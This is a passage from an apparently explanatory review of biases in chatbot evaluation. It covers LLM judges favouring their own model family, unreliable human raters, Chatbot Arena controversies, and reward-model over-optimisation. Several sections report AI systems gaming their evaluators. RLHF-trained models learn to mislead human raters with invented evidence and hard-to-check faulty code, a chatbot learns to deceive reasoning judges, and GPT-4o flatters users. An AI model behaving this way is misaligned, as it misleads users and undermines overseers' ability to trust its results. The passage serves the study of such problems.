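The other three judges are not neutral, since each favours its own family over *f*. They therefore rate *f* a little too low, which makes the gap between them and *f*'s own judge a little too wide. The published lift is 4/3 of the advantage measured against the average of all four judges. That advantage ranges from 2.6 to 6.3 points instead of 3.4 to 8.4, and averages about 5 points instead of 6.7.

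The effect held up in most of the checks. It stayed about the same when the researchers controlled for answer length, style and estimated quality. It also stayed the same on a smaller set of comparisons when they added verdicts from two human annotators, although the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items. Across 72 ways of running the analysis, the average lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

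These were poor judges by current standards. They matched the annotators' shared verdict only 57.1% of the time, with ties allowed, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Random noise alone can't explain a rate above 50%, so some of the judges must have been choosing by position. Every changed verdict was counted as a tie, which hides any family preference in that pair. Among pairs whose verdict didn't change, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating this as the true figure, because some judges supplied far more of these pairs than others, but a judge with more consistent verdicts could well show a larger family preference than 6.7 points.

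### Why relatives' answers may appeal to a judge

A judge may favour a related model's answers without recognising their source. Language models assign probabilities to text, and answers from the judge's own model family are more predictable to it. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the judge gave each word or word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability, on average, that it gave those in an unrelated model's answer. When the researchers added this predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%.

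Predictability may not cause 61% of family preference, because something else, such as a shared standard for good answers, could make the text both more predictable and more appealing. To settle the question, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

If predictability matters, it would also help to explain preference leakage, since a chatbot trained on a judge's answers learns to write text that is predictable to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) tested several models and benchmarks and found that judges favoured their "student" models, the chatbots trained on data from the judge or a related model. It also concluded that this effect is harder to detect than other known biases of language-model judges.

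A developer could measure a judge's bias toward chatbots trained on its answers by having two judges grade the same responses. The developer would train two copies of one base model, copy A on answers from model 1 and copy B on answers from model 2, and then have both models judge A's responses against B's. If model 1 gives A a 60% win rate and model 2 gives it 48%, the verdicts differ by 12 points. Assuming the two judges are equally biased, each adds about 6 points to its own student's win rate, and A's fair win rate is 54%.

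Outside an experiment, it is much harder to tell whether a judge is related to the chatbot it grades. A chatbot's name usually reveals its maker, but not which models wrote or labelled its training data. Public datasets often combine the output of several models, and ordinary web text now includes chatbot answers. A developer may therefore choose a judge from another company without knowing that the chatbot was trained on its output.

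### How much of a reported gain this could explain

The three relations affect a measured gain differently, depending on whether the bias was there before training. Suppose a judge adds 5 points to any related chatbot's win rate against an unrelated baseline. The true win rate rises from 47% to 53%, a gain of 6 points:

| Situation | Win rate before training | Win rate after training | Measured gain |
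|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated judge | 47% | 53% | 6 points |
| Judge from the candidate's family | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
| Judge that produced the new training data | 47% | 58% | 11 points |

Family preference raises the win rates of both the old and new versions of a chatbot, so it mostly cancels out of the gain. It is a bigger problem for a claim that the chatbot beats a rival, because the full 5 points count there. With preference leakage, the training meant to improve the chatbot also makes it related to the judge, so the whole bias shows up as improvement. The same would happen if a developer used a related judge for the new version and an unrelated one for the old.

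A reasonable estimate from Awuni and colleagues' data is that family preference adds 3 to 6 points to a chatbot's win rate, though newer judges may differ. People draw conclusions from much smaller gaps. The median gap between neighbouring chatbots in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points in May 2026. A judge related to the baseline would instead lower the candidate's win rate by a similar amount. Switching from a judge in the baseline's family to one in the candidate's could therefore raise the win rate by about 10 points with no change in either chatbot.

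The effect could be much larger when a model grades its own answers. Yang and colleagues' results imply distortions ranging from about 30 points in favour of the judge's own answers to about 23 points against them, though some of this may come from taste or from errors in the quality scores. Self-preference looks modest when averaged over many judges, but a developer can't infer much about a particular judge from that average.

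Subtracting a standard amount whenever a judge is related to the chatbot would be a mistake, because even judges from one company can differ from human voters in opposite directions. Han and Kim (2026) found in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* that Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's chatbots more than human voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured them less.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy, already common, is to hide the chatbots' names. This prevents a judge from responding to a brand name, but an answer's wording, layout and reasoning can still resemble the judge's own. Han and Kim left the names out of their prompts, and their judges still clearly favored some makers over others.

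A developer can also reword the answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reliably reduced self-preference. When they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers, self-preference came back. They suggest that a judge can recognise its own answers by meaning as well as by style.

Misreading may explain part of this. Their test used multiple-choice questions about long texts, and a judge that misread the text while answering may misread it again while judging. Rewording leaves the chosen option the same, so the judge would keep agreeing with it. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this test, two of three judges favored their own answers no more than they favored other models' wrong answers. Rewording also has a drawback when comparing chatbots, because clear writing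 is part of what makes an answer good.

How a judge applies its grading criteria also affects its bias. Yang and colleagues had judges compare the two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won on most of them won overall. Among the most biased judges, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average compared with scoring each answer on its own on the same criteria. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat with a bias of about 21 points.

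Giving judges grading criteria doesn't remove family preference either. In Awuni and colleagues' main analysis, the judges used a rubric and showed an average lift of 6.7 points, about the same as the 6.3 points under a neutral prompt. Criteria that a program can check, such as whether the code runs, should leave less room for bias than "depth" or "clarity", but they cover only part of what users want.

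Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues reported that it reduced harmful self-preference on their checkable tasks. After controlling for hard questions, Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped some judges but made the problem worse for others, including several Qwen models.

The most direct remedy is to exclude every judge related to either the candidate or the baseline. If that isn't practical, a developer can use one judge related to each and average their scores, but the biases cancel only if they are equal. In Awuni and colleagues' data, averaging a Llama judge and a Gemma judge would still leave Gemma with an undeserved advantage of about 2 points over Llama. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how the results change with the panel's make-up. When one judge in their panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5%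 of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

### Unrelated judges with the same tastes

Excluding judges related to the candidate does not make the remaining judges independent of it or of one another. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and often towards similar ideas of a helpful answer. Awuni and colleagues cite 2025 work by Goel and others that found that judges favour models that behave like them, and models from different companies can behave alike.

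Han and Kim summarise Arena's analysis of judges related to the chatbots they grade, published on 30 September 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from the live site in 2026, including some in which the judge had written one of the answers. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. They also agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

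If twelve judges were each right 65% of the time and made independent errors, their unanimous verdicts would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But each comparison had only one voter, and if users split about 61 to 39, even a judge that always picked the majority's preference would match a single vote only 61% of the time. The 60.6% could therefore reflect errors that the judges share, ordinary disagreement among voters, or both.

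The judges' close agreement with each other is harder to attribute to the voters. It suggests that models from different companies have similar preferences, some of which people may not share. A chatbot trained towards those preferences would show a gain under most of the twelve judges, including those from companies unconnected to it.

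## How reliable human raters and voters are

Disagreement between model judges and Arena's voters matters more if the voters are reliable. Like automatic judges, people make both random and systematic mistakes. They make random mistakes when they misread a sentence or guess between two close answers. Their mistakes are systematic when something about an answer misleads most of them in the same way. Collecting more votes averages out only the random mistakes.

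### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of five raters will be right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 will be right 98% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer contains a persuasive error, so each rater picks the better one only 35% of the time. The majority of five will then be right 24% of the time, and the majority of 25 will be right 6% of the time.

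Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total, enough to make chance a minor concern in many comparisons. But if voters' preference for a confident tone adds 5 points to a candidate's win rate, collecting more votes will not remove that bias.

High agreement between raters doesn't rule out shared mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had engineering and computer science students judge whether programs were correct. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but a student's verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only thing linking the students' verdicts, the correlation between them would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from something else, probably their habit of running a few simple tests, which the same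 faulty programs could pass.

### How often people agree

In the studies described so far, two people gave the same verdict on about 63% to 65% of comparisons, or on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were left out. If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, and each rater matched the underlying preference with probability *p*, two raters would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 81% would then imply that each rater is right 89% of the time, and 65% would imply 77%. In practice, some disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes.

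There is less direct evidence on crowd voters, because an ordinary Chatbot Arena comparison gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. The site's designers reported that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Studies of paid raters often give a chance-corrected figure instead, such as the 0.37 to 0.55 that Meta reported for helpfulness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark whether answers contained various errors, and used Gwet's AC1 to measure how well the workers agreed. This statistic corrects for chance but gives no credit for near-agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer.

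They called this good agreement, but a high AC1 is weak evidence that raters can find errors when those errors are rare. Two raters who each flagged a random 5% of answers would agree on 90.5% of them, because both mostly answer "no error", and their AC1 would be about 0.9.

### What a tie means

Between 30% and 40% of the votes in three public Chatbot Arena datasets are ties. The usual ranking methods treat a tie as a sign that two chatbots are equally good and move their scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on about 160,000 votes in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They went through the votes in order, predicted each result (win, loss or tie) from the scores so far, and then updated the scores. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating the scores after every vote and once skipping the update after ties.

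Skipping rating updates for ties improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the systems were still tested on predicting ties. With the Bradley–Terry method on votes about search tools, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. If ties were good evidence of equal ability, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

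Ties seem to depend more on the prompt than on how close the two chatbots' scores are. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both chatbots can easily give the same right answer. The gap between the chatbots' scores had almost no effect.

This need not conflict with the finding by Bakshi and colleagues that ties are more common between versions of one model than between unrelated models. Versions of one model often write nearly the same answer, while unrelated chatbots can write very different answers even when their scores are equal.

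A tie can mean that both answers were good enough, that both were bad, or that the voter saw no difference. Adding easy prompts to a test can also shrink a candidate's lead, even if neither chatbot has changed, because easy prompts can produce more ties. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of decisive votes and each tie counts as half a win. Its win rate is 57% if 30% of votes are ties, and 54% if 60% are.

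### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone stops people noticing mistakes. They had five chatbots summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They instructed the chatbots to make some answers cautious, some assertive, some simple and some technical, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers acted as the experts and checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error.

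| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They found errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

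The researchers' percentages come from roughly 60 answers per style, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is too wide to show whether the assertive answers contained more errors, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on those answers is much larger than 10 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, which could have made them stricter.

Part of the gap may come from how Hosking and colleagues combined the ratings. In their first experiment, they took the most common verdict of four crowdworkers, and they used a similar set-up here. If only one person in four notices an error, this rule discards the correct verdict. Haste probably contributed too, because the study paid £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes checking both answers.

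Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the result, because crowdworkers also missed repetition, which a reader can spot without looking anything up. They found repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

Confident answers also got higher marks for quality. A separate group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show how much tone itself affected the scores. In the first experiment, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did.

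Training on human preferences could make a chatbot sound more certain without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat was more assertive than other chatbots with the same quality score. They called this preliminary evidence, since the chatbots differed in many other ways.

### Approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used tasks with known answers, so they could compare the gain people perceived with the real gain.

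In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model, and they earned more for correct decisions.

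The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model fitted either to Chatbot Arena votes or to people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the simple checks their raters tended to run.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
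|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that raters considered correct, rose in all three cases, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. A developer who relied on these raters would have reported a 14-point gain in programming, almost none of which was real.

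The questions had only two options, so the 58.5% error rate is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Adding more raters could have made the result worse, as in the example of the persuasive error.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task, so a few gullible people could not explain the increase. Raters also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

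The trained models invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could find its mistake more easily.

These were small models with 7 billion parameters, and the raters worked under time pressure on difficult material. The programming reward was also close to a reward for fooling a quick check. The version with Chatbot Arena votes is more worrying because it produced a similar rise in accepted errors and many developers use that kind of data. The experiment does not show how often this happens with ordinary requests, where people may know the subject or have time to check.

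### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

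In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what it knew before the release:

| Evidence | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update |
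| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot. A larger trial would probably have strengthened the case for release, because these measures did not capture sycophancy.

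The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the same kind of feedback helped train and test the model, a preference for agreeable answers could have affected both steps.

This is OpenAI's own early account, without figures from the trial, and the company changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. User feedback helped reveal the problem within days of the release, so people could notice the flattery. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the user trial looks good.

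### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The public voters on Chatbot Arena also respond to how an answer looks and sounds. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, introduced a way to adjust for this. It adds four style features to the Bradley–Terry formula: length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that chatbot A beats chatbot B become

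(s_A − s_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where s_A and s_B are the chatbots' scores. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their total and then put on a common scale. An answer of 40 tokens therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while 520 tokens hardly differs from 500. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. The program estimates the scores and the γ values together, then ranks the chatbots by score alone.

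Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two chatbots have equal scores and one gives an answer that is one unit longer on the common scale, the longer answer should win about 56% of decisive votes, an advantage of about 43 Elo points.

The adjustment moved some chatbots a long way in the overall ranking, where several can share a place:

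| Chatbot | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Like the length correction for model judges, style control may remove some of a chatbot's real advantage. LMSYS warned that length and quality can have a common cause. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it longer and can also make it better. A chatbot can therefore fall in rank under style control even if voters hadn't overrated it.

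*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, using a language model to label the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. After adjustment for the other features, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and emojis had almost none. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the chatbots that dropped under the new adjustment.

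### Llama 4 and private testing

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it used an experimental version to get a high place on Chatbot Arena but released a different version to the public. The site's team said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. The team published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

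Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before Llama 4's launch. It argued that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledged this.

Testing many variants can raise a developer's best score by luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 Elo points, the best score will be about 10 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a boost of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. It adds that the boost fades as new votes arrive, and that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

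LMArena is probably right that luck alone gives only a small and temporary advantage. However, real variants differ, so private testing also helps a developer find the one voters like best, and new votes won't remove that lead. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers identify their best models. That holds if voters prefer the variant for its quality, but a developer could also be choosing the variant with the most flattering tone or the most convenient length.

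The two sides also disputed who benefits from the site's data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the data, while LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this difference is due to definitions, because the paper separately counted models that had public weights but were not fully open. Those models received 29.7%, which brings the paper's total for both groups to 38.6%.

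The paper also claimed that training on the site's data can more than double a chatbot's performance. In its experiment, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of Arena data in training increased from 0% to 70%. LMArena objected that the result came from Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, so it does not show that human voters would see the same improvement.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants, subject to capacity. It agreed to label a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

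The critics wanted developers to publish every score and to test at most about three variants at a time. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that the Arena team's first public reply had avoided the issue of selective disclosure. He asked for a note beside each top model listing how many variants the developer had tried and how they scored. Unlike a "provisional" label, this would let readers judge the selection for themselves.

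### Arena's factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checks. Automated search agents pick out the claims in each answer that they can check on the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

Arena then looks for the scores that best fit both kinds of result. Leaving out a small technical penalty, it minimises

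(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the fact-checks),

where *w* is 25% by default. A chatbot doesn't lose a comparison for making no checkable claims, but it can lose for making false ones. Refusing to answer would still cost it votes. The adjustment is optional, and users have to switch it on to see it.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. On ordinary text prompts, 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

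Most of the chatbots that voters rank highest lose points as the weight on facts increases. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. The preference and factuality scores have a weak positive correlation.

Scores based on votes have risen over time for nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI's models had also become steadily more factually accurate. Google's most factual models were still Gemini 2.5, although it had released newer ones. A gain in votes is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has become more accurate.

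The search agents that do the fact-checks are themselves an automatic judge. Arena calibrated them on human-checked claims, but their errors could still favour some chatbots. Averaging the claims can also largely hide one dangerous mistake among nine trivial truths.

### Choosing the reference judgment

If a request has a checkable answer, a test or answer key is usually a better reference than votes. Wen and colleagues used an average of 34 tests per programming problem, while their raters typically wrote two or three. Tests still cover only part of what users want, since a program can pass all of them and be hard to maintain.

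Experts are more useful when a mistake matters but no simple test can find it, as with advice on a lease. They also need time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions, while the raters who were often misled had three minutes. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated raters, or combining several opinions more carefully.

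Experts are a less obvious choice of judge for matters of taste. A lawyer may prefer lease advice that lists every exception, while a tenant may reasonably prefer two clear paragraphs. The person giving a wedding toast is probably the best judge of it. Chiang and colleagues have called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and Arena argues that rewarding style is legitimate because good communication is part of a good answer. On this view, raw votes record what people chose, while style control estimates what they would have chosen if the answers had been similar in style.

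A vote can still misrepresent what the voter wants. Someone who picks a confident but false answer about a lease probably wanted a true one, and would change the vote after learning of the mistake. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery today may regret following its advice next month. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This approach still targets users' preferences, but it requires asking people again after they have seen how the advice turned out.

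## Gains graded by the judge used in training

When a developer trains a chatbot against a judge, the judge's score almost always goes up. Part of the rise comes from better answers and part from answers that the judge overrates. Training rewards both, so the longer it runs, the greater the risk of over-optimisation, where the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

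### How selection spoils an accurate judge

Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a judge scores them with random errors that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The judge will pick the better of two random answers to the same prompt about 80% of the time, which would be a good result on most of the tests described so far.

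Now the chatbot writes 16 answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The kept answers have an average score of 2.16 but an average true quality of 1.44, so a third of the measured gain isn't real. The judge overrates the kept answers because an answer is more likely to be kept if the judge has made an error in its favour. It doesn't overrate the 16 answers as a group.

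Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

In the example, that is two-thirds of the score. Stronger selection still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score. Random error of this kind can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss.

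True quality falls only if the judge's errors get worse as the answers change. A reward model is trained on ordinary answers, and training against it then pushes the chatbot towards unusual ones. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's data, it may reward length without limit, and the chatbot will keep writing more after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen trained chatbots do this in other experiments.

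*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and describes reward hacking as training that increases the bias. When the same judge grades the gain, all of the added bias counts as improvement, as it does with preference leakage.

### The gold-model experiments of 2022

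Tracking this process requires far more labels than people can cheaply supply. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore used a large reward model in place of people and called it the gold model. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and always marked the one it scored higher as the better one. This produced 100,000 labels.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.
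3. They improved a chatbot's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

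R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gold score minus its value before training, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant α describes how fast the gold score improves with distance, and β describes how quickly that improvement diminishes. Both depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a distance of 2.5 and a gold score of 1.25. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers per prompt:

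| Distance | Answers per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |

With these values, a developer who goes from 150 to 22,000 answers per prompt gets a higher proxy score but the same gold score.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5, with a gold score of 1.8. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

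Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it successfully predicted results with up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from training than a smaller one but over-optimised about as much.

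A common precaution is to penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that point, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on the training settings.

The gold model was a substitute for human raters, but its labels had none of their inconsistency. The experiments also treat the gold score as true quality, so they don't cover cases where training misleads the raters themselves.

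*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, even though they don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores, the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

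### Noisy labels in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether inconsistent labels make over-optimisation more likely. They started from a LLaMA chatbot with 7 billion parameters and collected comparisons of its answers from three sources:

- crowdworkers
- a single GPT-4 prompt
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, with 25% of the labels reversed at random to imitate human inconsistency.

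The researchers fitted reward models to each set of labels and used them to train chatbots. They measured win rates against an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, using the same kind of annotator that had supplied the labels. In the table below, noise is how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The last column gives human verdicts on chatbots trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning method. Before PPO training, the chatbot's win rate with human judges was 44%.

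| Source of labels | Noise | Win rate during training | Final win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rose, then fell | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with reversals | 0.43 | Rose, then fell | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No fall | 50% |

The first row is the best evidence here that over-optimisation is more than a side effect of using a gold model. People supplied the labels, and people also judged the chatbot less favourably once training had gone too far. A developer who used only the GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer.

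Dubois and colleagues suggest that noisy labels produce worse reward models, which are easier to exploit. A further test gives this some support, since over-optimisation was strongest with both reversed labels and varied annotators, and seemed to appear with reversed labels alone. But in the GPT-4 condition, GPT-4 was both the labeller and the final judge, so it could also have missed a decline that people would have noticed.

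The second row shows that a measured gain can be misleading. The judge was the pool of simulated annotators that had labelled the training data, this time without the random reversals. It gave the chatbot a win rate of 36.7% before training and 46.8% after, a gain of 10 points. People gave it 44% before and 43% after.

The simulation was still useful for choosing a training method. It ranked methods in almost the same order as a parallel experiment that used human labels and human judges (rank correlation 0.98). A developer could have used it to choose PPO, then retrained on human labels and had people measure the gain.

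### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it scores an answer from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its labels to train smaller judges, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

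Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoned before scoring. The researchers used the judges to train three small chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Both the training judge and the gold judge then scored the chatbots on 1,000 new prompts.

The 2022 pattern recurred with non-reasoning judges. Most chatbots reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. This happened with judges of every size, though with larger ones the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. The researchers tried four strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model, and none prevented the fall. Giving the training judge criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt didn't help either.

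With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. But when the researchers inspected 100 examples, they found that the Llama chatbot had learned to deceive the judges instead of helping users, and that it did so consistently. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this deception, but the judge still failed to detect it.

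The answers also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues studied. This test used different prompts from training, and its judge compared pairs of answers. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training. The researchers tested the Llama chatbot from the main experiment and another trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs. The win rates below are adjusted for style and measured against Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts.

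| Chatbot | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
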